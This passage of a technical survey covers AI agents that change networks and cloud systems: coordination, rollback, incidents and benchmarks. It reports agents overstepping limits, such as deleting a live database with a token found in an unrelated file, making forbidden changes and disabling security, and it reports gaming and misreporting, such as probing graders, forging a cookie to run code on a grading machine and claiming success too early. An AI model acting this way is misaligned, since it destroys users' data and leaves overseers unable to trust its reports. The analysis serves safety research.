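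The simplest solution is to let only one agent make changes at a time, as the STRATUS system for repairing cloud services does with a lock. The others then have to wait, perhaps for many minutes. Another solution is to send every change through one service that keeps track of what everyone has planned. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes such a service, Statesman, which Microsoft ran in ten Azure datacenters. The paper explains the need for it using a conflict like the one above, between two conventional programs.

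Statesman keeps three descriptions of the network: the observed state, the state that each program proposes, and the target state. Programs read the observed state and submit proposals, but cannot change the switches directly. A checker adds the proposals to the current target one at a time and tests whether each result satisfies the invariants. If it does, the result becomes the new target, and a separate program sends the commands. If not, the checker rejects the proposal and gives the reason.

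In the example, Statesman accepts the proposal to shut down B and adds it to the target. When the proposal to shut down A arrives, the checker treats B as already down, even if B is still running. Shutting down A as well would disconnect the rack, so the checker rejects the proposal.

The deployed version's two invariants required all racks to stay connected and 99% of rack pairs to keep at least half of their normal capacity. In one trace, two programs ran without information about each other. One was upgrading groups of four switches and could normally take two out of service at once. The other then shut down a faulty link in one group. Because that link was already down, Statesman let the upgrade program take out the switch on it together with one other, but the program had to take out the last two switches one at a time.

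Programs can also propose conflicting values for the same setting. Statesman either accepts the newer value or uses locks with two priority levels. Before upgrading a border router, for example, the upgrade program takes the high-priority lock. The program that manages traffic can no longer get its own lock on that router, so it moves its traffic elsewhere. The upgrade starts when the router's load reaches zero.

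An agent could submit proposals to such a service like any other program. Checking took under eight seconds in most datacenters, which is short compared with an agent's own planning. But three weaknesses remain:

- **Changes that bypass the service.** Operators once reset a switch to its factory software by hand, and Statesman automatically reinstalled the newer version. That was useful, but Statesman could undo a deliberate emergency change in the same way.
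- **Missing invariants.** The two that Microsoft chose concern physical connections and capacity, so they would not detect a routing loop.
- **The order of changes.** The checker tests the target but not the steps towards it. Suppose A is down and the target already includes turning it back on. A proposal to shut down B would pass, but B could go down before A is working again.

### Letting agents repair conflicts afterwards

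*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a less obvious conflict on a Kubernetes cluster. A faulty rollout had left several services running a bad version of their software. One agent had to find and repair them all, while another had to create a canary copy of one of the services. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the canary agent read the software version before the repair. Both reported success, but the canary was running the bad version. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the good version.

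The researchers built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks prevented most errors but were barely faster than running the agents one after the other. Agents tend to read widely at the start, so each often held a lock that the other needed, and one of them had to restart. Another standard method lets both agents work freely and restarts one if they conflict. That method was 7% slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens.

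CoAgent instead sets the agents' order in advance but lets them work at the same time. When the first agent changes something that the other has already read, CoAgent notifies the other, which judges whether the change matters and repairs its own work if so. In the canary example, the repair took a single command. Across all the tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns. In five of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

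This works only if the agents make every change through tools that declare what they read and write. Most of these tools must also be able to undo their effects. If a tool can't undo its effects, CoAgent delays its action until all the agents ahead in the order have finished.

CoAgent also guarantees only the final result, after both agents have finished and handled their notifications. Their changes take effect before then. This was harmless for a canary that was not yet receiving traffic, but if two agents drain switches A and B, the rack may lose its connection before the notification arrives.

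## Undoing a change, and changes that cannot be undone

When a faulty change gets past every check, operators usually roll it back, returning the system to an earlier recorded configuration or state. Rollback also lets an agent try a repair without being certain it will work. But rollback reverses only recorded effects, and it requires a working route to the system.

### Rollback in systems that declare their state

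In a declarative system, an operator rolls back by declaring the old configuration again, without writing a command to reverse each step. Suppose a Kubernetes cluster is running three copies of version 7 of a program, and an upgrade to version 8 fails. The operator restores the description that names version 7, and the reconciliation software starts and stops copies until the cluster matches it.

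A rollback is itself a change, with its own transient states. In the firewall example, running the four safe steps backwards would return the guests to filter F1, make F2 allow everything, wait, and then return the students to F2. This order is unsafe because a guest's SSH packet already on its way to F2 could reach it after it stops blocking and get through. A safe rollback has to wait before making F2 allow everything.

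Restoring the configuration may also leave other damage in place:

- **Data.** If the new version has saved prices in cents, the old version will still read them as dollars after the rollback. Similarly, if an agent reverses the one-line Terraform edit that replaced a virtual machine, Terraform builds another machine of the old type, but files that existed only on the original disk do not return.
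- **Connections.** A firewall that gets its old rules back doesn't get back its record of open connections, so users may have to reconnect.
- **Load.** Queues and retries can keep a service overloaded. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers restored DynamoDB's address by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption to EC2 lasted another eleven hours.

The recorded configuration may be faulty too. At Azure Front Door, the snapshot of the last known good configuration already contained the fault.

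### Compensating actions

When an operator cannot restore the earlier state, a compensating action may counteract the change. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, and then fails to book a car. It can't erase the bookings, but it can cancel them. Database researchers proposed this in 1987 for long operations they called sagas, in which each step is paired with another that reverses its effect.

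| Action | Possible remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Change a firewall rule | Restore the old rule | Packets wrongly dropped or let through in the meantime |
| Rent a server | Cancel it | The charge for the time used |
| Email customers | Send a correction | The first email |
| Publish a password by mistake | Replace the password | Anything an intruder did with it |
| Delete the only copy of a database | None | The loss of the data |

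The trip example comes from *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026). The RAC system logs every tool call outside the model. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the error seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order and gives the agent a summary. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, and a language model fills in any pairs they leave out.

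In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the system had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and an ordinary agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, both failed all three times, which Perera and colleagues tentatively attribute to hallucination. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that a reliable log isn't enough when a model still has to work out how to reverse each action.

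When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous for an agent with access to live infrastructure, because the actions that can't be undone are often the most destructive. It would be safer to refuse any action that has no known undo.

### The no-regression rule of STRATUS

STRATUS follows that stricter policy. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe it as a system that repairs cloud services without human intervention. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. An ordinary program controls which agent runs next.

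STRATUS measures the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|.

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers about availability or speed), and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Each attempted repair is a transaction with three steps:

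1. **Checkpoint.** The repair agent records the current state.
2. **Execute.** It runs a sequence of commands.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the system has not crashed and its severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the agent keeps the result. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. It depends on three assumptions: only one agent can change the system at a time, the undo restores the recorded state exactly, and a transaction contains at most 20 commands.

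Let b be the severity when STRATUS first detects the failure. The claim is that severity never exceeds b in any state outside a transaction. The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start, when severity equals b. Now suppose that it is true of the current state. Three things can happen next:

- An agent only reads. The state stays the same, so its severity is still at most b.
- A transaction commits. The rule allows this only if severity has not risen, so it is still at most b.
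- A transaction aborts. The exact undo returns the system to the state before the transaction, whose severity was at most b.

The claim therefore holds after any number of steps, and the argument does not depend on the limit of 20 commands. That limit keeps transactions short and simple, and Chen and colleagues chose the number after finding that agents' success rates levelled off at around 15 steps.

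To make exact undo realistic, STRATUS stores each object's earlier state on a stack and restores the objects in reverse order. It replaces some destructive actions with recoverable ones. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume. It forbids other actions, such as deleting a namespace (a section of a Kubernetes cluster), which would also delete everything inside. It also blocks interactive sessions and chained commands, partly because they are hard to check. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the agent's commands would have made the system hang when using GPT-4o.

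Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may fail to block a destructive command, and that perfect undo is difficult for application data and effects outside the cluster. The proof also does not cover changes that no agent makes. If a disk fails while an agent is reading logs, severity can rise above b even though every agent has obeyed the rule.

The formula can also miss harm. Suppose an alert counts 1 and a violated agreement counts 2. A repair that reduces six alerts to one but violates two agreements lowers severity from 6 to 5, so STRATUS keeps it. The formula doesn't count lost data, so deleting a rarely used table might not raise severity until somebody needs the data. Because the rule accepts equal severity, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever repair anything.

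### What the benchmarks show about undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into small cloud systems. All three language models used in the tests date from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The table compares STRATUS with each benchmark's own reference agent.

| Model | STRATUS, AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Reference agent | STRATUS, ITBench (18 problems) | Reference agent |
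|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 7.7% | 19.4% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 15.4% | 28.0% | 5.7% |

STRATUS was slower than the reference agent because it kept trying. With GPT-4o, it averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for the reference agent. It decides whether to stop by checking alerts, component health and responses to test requests. In one problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS continued until it found the cause.

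To measure the benefit of undo, the researchers removed parts of the system and ran it again with GPT-4o:

| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries from wherever the last attempt ended | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| A single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Without undo, failed repairs had left the system in a worse state, and the next attempt rarely succeeded. On ITBench, undo did not change the success rate. Restarting the faulty component was enough to solve eight of its problems, because a restart removed the injected fault. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not fix real failures with a lasting cause, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. The evidence that undo helps agents succeed therefore comes from six problems in one benchmark. Neither success rate measures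 undo's value for safety.

### What users experience before the undo

Chen and colleagues give an example of a repair that fails. The agent stops every copy of a service, installs a faulty version and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. STRATUS aborts the repair, and severity returns to 15.

The guarantee holds in this example because it covers only the states before and after the transaction, and severity is 15 in both. During the transaction, however, users experienced severities of 24 and 30. Successful repairs can also raise severity temporarily. In another example, an upgrade reduces severity from 15 to 11 but first raises it to 22.

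The two kinds of guarantee can be written side by side, with xₜ as the state of the system at time t:

- No regression between transactions: μ(s) ≤ b for every state s outside a transaction
- No regression at any moment: μ(xₜ) ≤ b for every t during the repair

The second is a version of the safety condition for every transient state, with severity as the invariant. Two-phase updates and verified orderings give this kind of guarantee for particular properties by avoiding the bad state rather than recovering from it. In the example, the agent could have started one copy of the new version while the old copies kept running, and tested it before sending it any traffic. A faulty version would then have failed without making the service worse, provided the cluster had room for the extra copy.

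The 20-command limit doesn't cap the harm, because a single command can stop a service until the agent chooses the next one. Harm also accumulates over repeated attempts. STRATUS allows nine retries, and it used at least five in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. If each of five failed attempts stopped a service for two minutes, users would lose it for ten minutes in total, even though every state outside a transaction would still have a severity of 15.

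An operator could shorten the bad period by aborting as soon as severity passes a ceiling, say 20. This would not prevent the bad period, because the system can measure a command's effect only after running it.

### Undoing one agent's work without erasing another's

STRATUS allows only one agent to write at a time, which also makes undoing changes simpler. Suppose instead that two agents are changing the same firewall. Agent A saves a copy of the rules and opens a port for a test. Agent B then blocks an attacker's address. When A's test fails, A restores its saved copy, which closes the port but also removes B's block.

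To avoid this, A must reverse only its own changes, which requires a record of who changed what. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose recording each task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes. Every tool call would carry an identifier for its task. To abort a task, the orchestrator (the program that assigns work to the agents) would undo all writes with that identifier, using a saved version where one exists and a compensating action where none does. Tasks with unrelated footprints could continue.

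The record has to include what each agent read, because one agent's work may depend on another's. If agent A creates a server and agent B then directs traffic to it, undoing only A's work sends users to a server that no longer exists. The orchestrator has to move the traffic away first, or ask B to revise its decision.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rollback can be technically possible and still wrong. In one example, part of a task finds times when three people are free, and another part invites them to meet at one of those times. The system then discovers the calendar data was out of date. It can restore the first part and run it again, but the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

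DART, their recovery system, restores part of a task only if the restore point meets four conditions:

- The system can identify exactly which part failed.
- The restore point comes after a complete step, with nothing half handed over.
- Running that part again does not repeat unrelated work.
- The rules for the tools involved allow the system to reverse their effects.

DART also checks whether a completed step has already used the output. If so, it blocks the partial rollback and runs the whole task again. In the tests, DART recovered correctly in every case of this kind, and an audit found no unsafe rollbacks. But people have to review the possible restore points in advance, and DART responds only to failures that produce a visible error. Running the whole task again doesn't recall the first invitations, so somebody still has to send a correction.

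Recovering the agent is difficult too. If an agent crashes halfway, rerunning its model may produce a different plan, and repeating its tool calls may repeat their side effects. Mraz and colleagues suggest logging every model output and tool response so that a restarted agent can reuse them up to the point of failure. They also suggest giving each tool call its own number so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates.

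The recovery method that Mraz and colleagues propose would require outside services to accept tentative writes that take effect only after confirmation, and to declare which operations are reversible. Their paper sets out a research programme. Its experiments measured how coding agents interfere with one another and did not test this method.

### Facebook, October 2021: no route back

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected its datacenters from one another and from the internet. The main source is the company's own account (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the datacenters. The command took down every backbone connection, and a bug kept an audit tool from stopping it.

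The backbone failure then made Facebook's DNS servers unreachable, although they were still working. Each server was designed to stop announcing its addresses if it lost contact with the datacenters, on the assumption that its own connection was bad. When the whole backbone failed, all the servers stopped announcing their addresses at once.

Engineers had no way to send the commands to reverse the change, though the reversal itself should have been simple. Both the normal network and the out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for emergencies, were down. Many internal repair tools also depended on DNS. Facebook sent engineers to the datacenters, where security measures slowed their entry and made the routers difficult to modify. DatacenterDynamics reports that employees were also locked out of their offices and that the outage lasted seven hours.

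Power use at individual datacenters had fallen by tens of megawatts, and even after engineers restored the backbone, a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They increased the load gradually, which they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, though they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

Communications of the ACM notes that the exact command and the details of the audit tool and its bug remain uncertain. When asked about the tool, Facebook referred to its published account. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a better check would have caught the command.

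In STRATUS's terms, this was a crash that should have led to an abort. But an exact undo is useless if the undo agent can't reach the system. An AI agent is especially vulnerable to this because it usually has to contact its language model over a network. If the agent's own change cuts that connection, it can't work out what went wrong or send the command to reverse it.

### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025: two accounts of a deletion

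In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The public accounts differ on the role of an AI agent.

According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also told the newspaper about a second incident involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer.

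In its public reply, Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It calls the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

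These explanations of the main incident are partly compatible, since an agent may have chosen to delete the environment and excessive access may have allowed it to. The claim that the agent chose deletion comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon's reply doesn't describe what the agent did. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, would help in either case.

Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone later removed the reference. Those documents concerned several incidents, so they don't establish what happened to Cost Explorer.

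Deleting and recreating a component can be a reasonable way to repair a declarative system. STRATUS solved many ITBench problems by restarting components, and Kubernetes replaces failed copies of a program the same way. This is safe when the declaration contains everything needed to rebuild the component and another copy serves users in the meantime. An environment may meet neither condition, and an agent that learned to delete and recreate disposable components may not notice.

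### PocketOS, April 2026: a database and its backups

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. The database was on a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

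Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they seemed to disappear with it. PocketOS restored the newest other backup, which was three months old, and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested through the API had no such delay.

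Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Early reports of permanent loss were therefore wrong, although PocketOS and its customers still went days without the recent data.

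The two companies disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, and complains that Railway gave every token full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process made it too easy to choose a broad one. The narrower tokens limit which projects or environments the holder can reach, so one restricted to staging would have protected the live database. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that could only change web addresses.

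Crane's account is the only source for the agent's task and its reasons. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. That is plausible, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

The missing delay had already affected another customer. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

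### How to keep undo possible

The simplest protection against a mistaken deletion is to delay it. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, whichever interface the request came through. It also delays the deletion of backups. The customer can cancel until the deadline.

The delay before a deletion becomes permanent must be longer than the time somebody needs to notice the mistake and undo it. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the trash itself, because it might do so as the next step of its plan. The law may also require some data, such as a customer's personal records, to be permanently deleted sooner.

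Delayed deletion protects a volume's data, but if the volume disconnects as soon as the agent requests deletion, users still have an outage until somebody restores it. An operator can avoid this by requiring the agent to check that nothing is using a volume before disconnecting it.

A backup should be stored so that a single event is unlikely to destroy both it and the original. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01%. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that someone misuses a credential to delete both, the chance of losing everything is at least 0.5%, or 50 times as high. The backup should therefore be in a different place and under a different account, which the agent's credentials cannot access.

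The age of a backup also matters. PocketOS had a backup outside the deleted volume, but restoring it meant losing three months of bookings. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes continuous archiving, which copies a database's log of changes to separate storage and can restore the database to a chosen moment, such as just before a mistaken deletion.

The same guide warns that a backup nobody has restored is unverified. In July 2026, a customer reported in the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) that a deleted volume could be reattached within the delay, but that it remained scheduled for deletion and its files were inaccessible. The volume held only development data. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database the same month after mistaking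 a live environment for a test one, and that only part of the data could be recovered from backups.

Operators also need a way to recover that the change cannot break. Before a risky change, an operator can list everything the rollback depends on: the network, DNS, the login system, the stored configuration, the agent's connection to its model and, as at Facebook, the building's doors. If the change could disable anything on the list, the operator needs another way to access the system. Some routers can also apply a configuration provisionally and restore the old one after a few minutes unless the operator confirms the change. If the new configuration cuts off the operator or the agent, no confirmation arrives and the router restores the old configuration on its own.

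An emergency route is also an extra way for an attacker to get in. Facebook's security measures slowed its recovery, but the company considered the better daily protection worth the delay. Agents are another reason to guard the route, because an agent that can find the emergency credentials in a file, as the one at PocketOS found its token, can damage the backups and recovery tools as easily as the live system.

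## What tests show about agents that change networks and clouds

Researchers test operations agents on small copies of real systems, where mistakes do no harm. A typical benchmark builds a network or cluster, injects a fault or sets a configuration task, and gives the agent tools and a time limit. When the agent stops, a program runs tests that the agent has not seen. The best agents now complete most tasks in several benchmarks, but the scores mainly describe the system's final state and give much less information about the states it passed through.

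### Five benchmarks and their results

Two of the benchmarks test agents on routers. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) runs vendors' router software in an emulator and gives agents goals such as steering traffic along a particular path. The researchers turned manuals and tutorials into 96 task templates, then varied the addresses and other details to make 480 tasks. Agents have 20 turns for each task. The researchers tested four models with and without extended reasoning, for 3,840 runs in all. *NetAgentBench* has only five tasks, from basic routing to repairing BGP filters, but allows 100 turns.

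The other three concern servers and services. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects 90 different failures into applications on Kubernetes, and the agent has to diagnose each one before repairing it. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 12 tasks on containers, virtual machines and physical servers, such as restoring power or deploying a storage cluster. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) breaks two real business applications and a replica of the messaging service Slack in 20 ways, while simulated users keep sending requests.

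The table gives the share of runs that passed completely.

| Benchmark, 2026 | Best result | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| NetAgentBench, April | GPT-5, 24% | Qwen3-Coder-30b 12%, Llama 3.3 7%, Qwen3-Coder-Next 5% |
| SREGym, May | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 61% | GPT-5.4 53%, Kimi K2.5 27% |
| NetConfArena, August | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 85% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 79%, Qwen3-32B 42%, Qwen3-8B 9% |
| InfraBench, August | Claude Fable 5, 78% | Grok 4.5 75%, Claude Opus 5 72%, 15 others 33% to 69% |
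| Incident-Arena, October | GPT-6 Astra, 59% | Claude Opus 5.5 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 44%, GPT-6 Sol 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37%, Claude Opus 5 36%, GLM-5.3 31%, GPT-5.6 Terra 28%, Grok 4.7 26%, Muse Spark 1.3 26% |

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 completed 72% of its attempts in InfraBench but only 36% in Incident-Arena, where the tasks and the definition of success differ. NetAgentBench's scores are low partly because the models it tested are older (GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Llama 3.3 from December 2024).

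Incident-Arena includes the newest models, but the ranking at the top is uncertain. It has only 20 tasks, so the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate runs from 43% to 74% and overlaps widely with that of Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's measured pass rate is 59%, but Fu and colleagues estimate that it would succeed three times in a row on only 41% of tasks. Among the eight models with five reasoning levels, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest level to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost more than doubled.

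### A passing run that blocked the wrong router

A run can pass every test and still do damage on the way. In one run that Liu and colleagues print in full, four routers named Core, Aria, Eason and Brick form a ring. They use RIP, a simple routing protocol in which a distance of 16 means that a destination is unreachable. One goal is to stop Eason from reaching a certain prefix behind Core. The agent went about it as follows:

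1. It added 16 to the distance that Core announces to Aria, expecting this to cut off Eason.
2. It waited 30 seconds and looked at the routes. Aria had no route to the prefix, while Eason could still reach it through Brick.
3. It inspected Core and found that the new rule had replaced an earlier one, which was steering traffic for a different prefix.
4. It removed the new rule, restored the earlier one and applied the block on Eason instead.

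The final network passed all the hidden tests, so the run counts as a full success. The prefixes were new to the network, so no existing traffic depended on them. In a network already in use, the same steps could have cut Aria off for more than 30 seconds and sent other traffic the wrong way.

The benchmarks differ in how much of this kind of harm they can detect.

| Benchmark | What determines the score | Other evidence about the run |
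|---|---|---|
| NetConfArena | Final routes and reachability | Rejected and repeated commands |
| NetAgentBench | Final state, the state after running the commands again, and valid commands | Bursts of destructive commands |
| SREGym | A correct diagnosis, a repaired fault and a healthy service | Time taken and commands used |
| InfraBench | Working service and, in some tasks, survival of a restart, intact data and cleanup | A later review of commands for dangerous actions |
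| Incident-Arena | Three minutes of healthy service afterwards, a lasting repair, intact data and no forbidden changes | Order and timing of the agent's actions |

Incident-Arena has the strictest test for unneeded changes, because a change outside the permitted list fails the run even if the service recovers. NetConfArena's checks are weaker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass while leaking routes or breaking connections that no test covers, and their metrics leave out transient routing behaviour.

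None of the five scores counts the service users lose while the agent is working. An agent that disconnected a rack for a minute and then reconnected it could receive full marks. The results therefore can't show whether an agent keeps an invariant at every moment, the guarantee that a two-phase update or a verified order provides.

### A repair aimed at a network fault that didn't exist

A failed run in SREGym shows how a plausible diagnosis can mislead an agent. The application was a set of small services written in Go, a language whose programs periodically pause to clear unused memory. The researchers made this clean-up run far too often and limited the available computing power, which together caused a metastable failure that kept the application slow. A full repair required correcting the setting, lifting the limit and restarting the services.

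1. The agent looked at traces, which record how long each part of a request takes. Calls from the front end to a service called profile took about 300 milliseconds.
2. It saw that the profile service itself finished its work in microseconds, and concluded that the network between the two was slow.
3. It submitted a very specific diagnosis: a rule on the profile service's network connection was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction.
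4. It proposed repairs that targeted this rule, which did not exist.
5. It never looked at the clean-up setting and never restarted the services, so the application stayed slow.

The diagnosis fitted the numbers the agent had, since two delays of 150 milliseconds add up to 300. But the clean-up setting affected every service, and the agent had explained the delay in only one. The agent would probably have found the mistake if it had measured another service, or listed the supposed network rule before trying to remove it.

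### How often agents misdiagnose a failure

The agents in SREGym gave a wrong diagnosis in 27% to 60% of runs without extra disturbances. When Clark and colleagues added short, unrelated faults, such as a program that crashed and restarted, every agent diagnosed fewer failures correctly. The agents tended to settle on the first anomaly they found. In one problem, the front end lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Claude Code nor STRATUS, the repair system with an undo agent, inspected the front end in any run. STRATUS blamed a low memory limit on another service, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software.

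Diagnosis is also hard for other recent models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%, on its ITBench-AA test, which requires a diagnosis but no repair.

Agents can repair failures they have misdiagnosed. In SREGym, they repaired 22% to 62% of these failures, compared with 68% to 89% of those they had diagnosed correctly. Sometimes a standard remedy such as a restart happened to work, and sometimes the agent noticed that the problem persisted and tried something else. STRATUS running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, twice as many as when it was correct.

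The hardest failures were caused by faults below the application or by a combination of faults. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61% of problems taken from older benchmarks, but its rate on 13 problems with new kinds of failure was only 28%. In one of the new problems, a disk returned read errors, and none of nine runs without disturbances identified the disk as the cause or suggested checking it.

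### Correct repairs with side effects

In Incident-Arena, agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 966 of those runs passed. Among the other 672 runs, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered, and 329 failed a safety check. Agents often spoiled their own repair. In 145 cases they moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 they corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

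Agents also often made changes outside their task. Fu and colleagues found forbidden changes in 448 of 1,948 failed runs, and most of those with detailed records affected a different part of the system from the one with the fault. Such changes were the main reason for 31% of Grok 4.7's failures but only 9% of GPT-6 Astra's.

InfraBench includes an incident from a university computing centre, in which a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the one on record. Some agents corrected the record but made a neighbouring server unreachable. In another task, the agent had to recover a database from its log of recent changes. Opening the database could make it discard the log, so an agent could destroy the data by inspecting it. Agents destroyed the data this way in at least one attempt with 13 of the 18 combinations of model and agent software.

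A review of 16,511 commands from InfraBench flagged 27 as dangerous. Because a language model did the review and the records don't show that it examined every command, these figures don't establish a rate of 0.16%. In 22 of the flagged commands, agents tried to find out how the test worked, and one agent retrieved a published solution. The other five were more directly harmful, deleting live copies of data or disabling a security system across a whole cluster to get around one faulty profile.

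An agent may also attack systems unrelated to its task. An early version of Incident-Arena left out information that the agent needed to submit its work. Claude Opus 5 responded by forging a cookie and running its own code on the machine that graded the test.

### Changes without observation

Weaker models often repeat an action without learning from the result. In NetConfArena, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning issued the same command as in the previous turn about half the time. Extended reasoning reduced this to 12%, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it.

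More capable agents can cause problems by trying more things. In *NetAgentBench*, GPT-5 had the highest success rate but also the highest rate of what the paper calls meltdowns, which occurred in 39% of its runs. Many of these were destructive spirals, in which at least three of five consecutive commands were destructive. Llama 3.3 had the lowest meltdown rate, 21%, mainly because it gave up after fewer than four turns on average.

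The better agents usually inspect the system before changing it. In SREGym, they ran between 19 and 28 read-only commands on average before their first change. They were less careful after the repair. In Incident-Arena, runs passed 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes after completing the reference solution, compared with 53% when it kept making changes.

### Premature claims of success

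Agents in Incident-Arena often announced success too soon. In 756 of the 1,948 failed runs, the service was still too slow or returning too many errors when the agent stopped. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. In tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs, and declared the work complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 runs passed.

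One experiment shows how a single check can mislead an agent. Fu and colleagues changed a task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent tested the database in the brief interval before the fault returned and reported that it had solved the problem. In the other six, it correctly reported that the fault remained.

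In InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup, though the cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one of these, agents had to remove a marker showing that an incident was still open, and they did so in one of 54 attempts. The service still runs if the marker is left in place, but the next engineer or agent may act on the false record.

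In 12% of its NetConfArena runs without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro configured the network correctly but ran out of its 20 turns before submitting the result. With extended reasoning, it submitted about 8% of tasks without configuring anything, often after the interface rejected its attempt to take several actions at once.

### Evidence from production

Published evidence is weaker for agents with more power. Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 sources and found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or repair systems.

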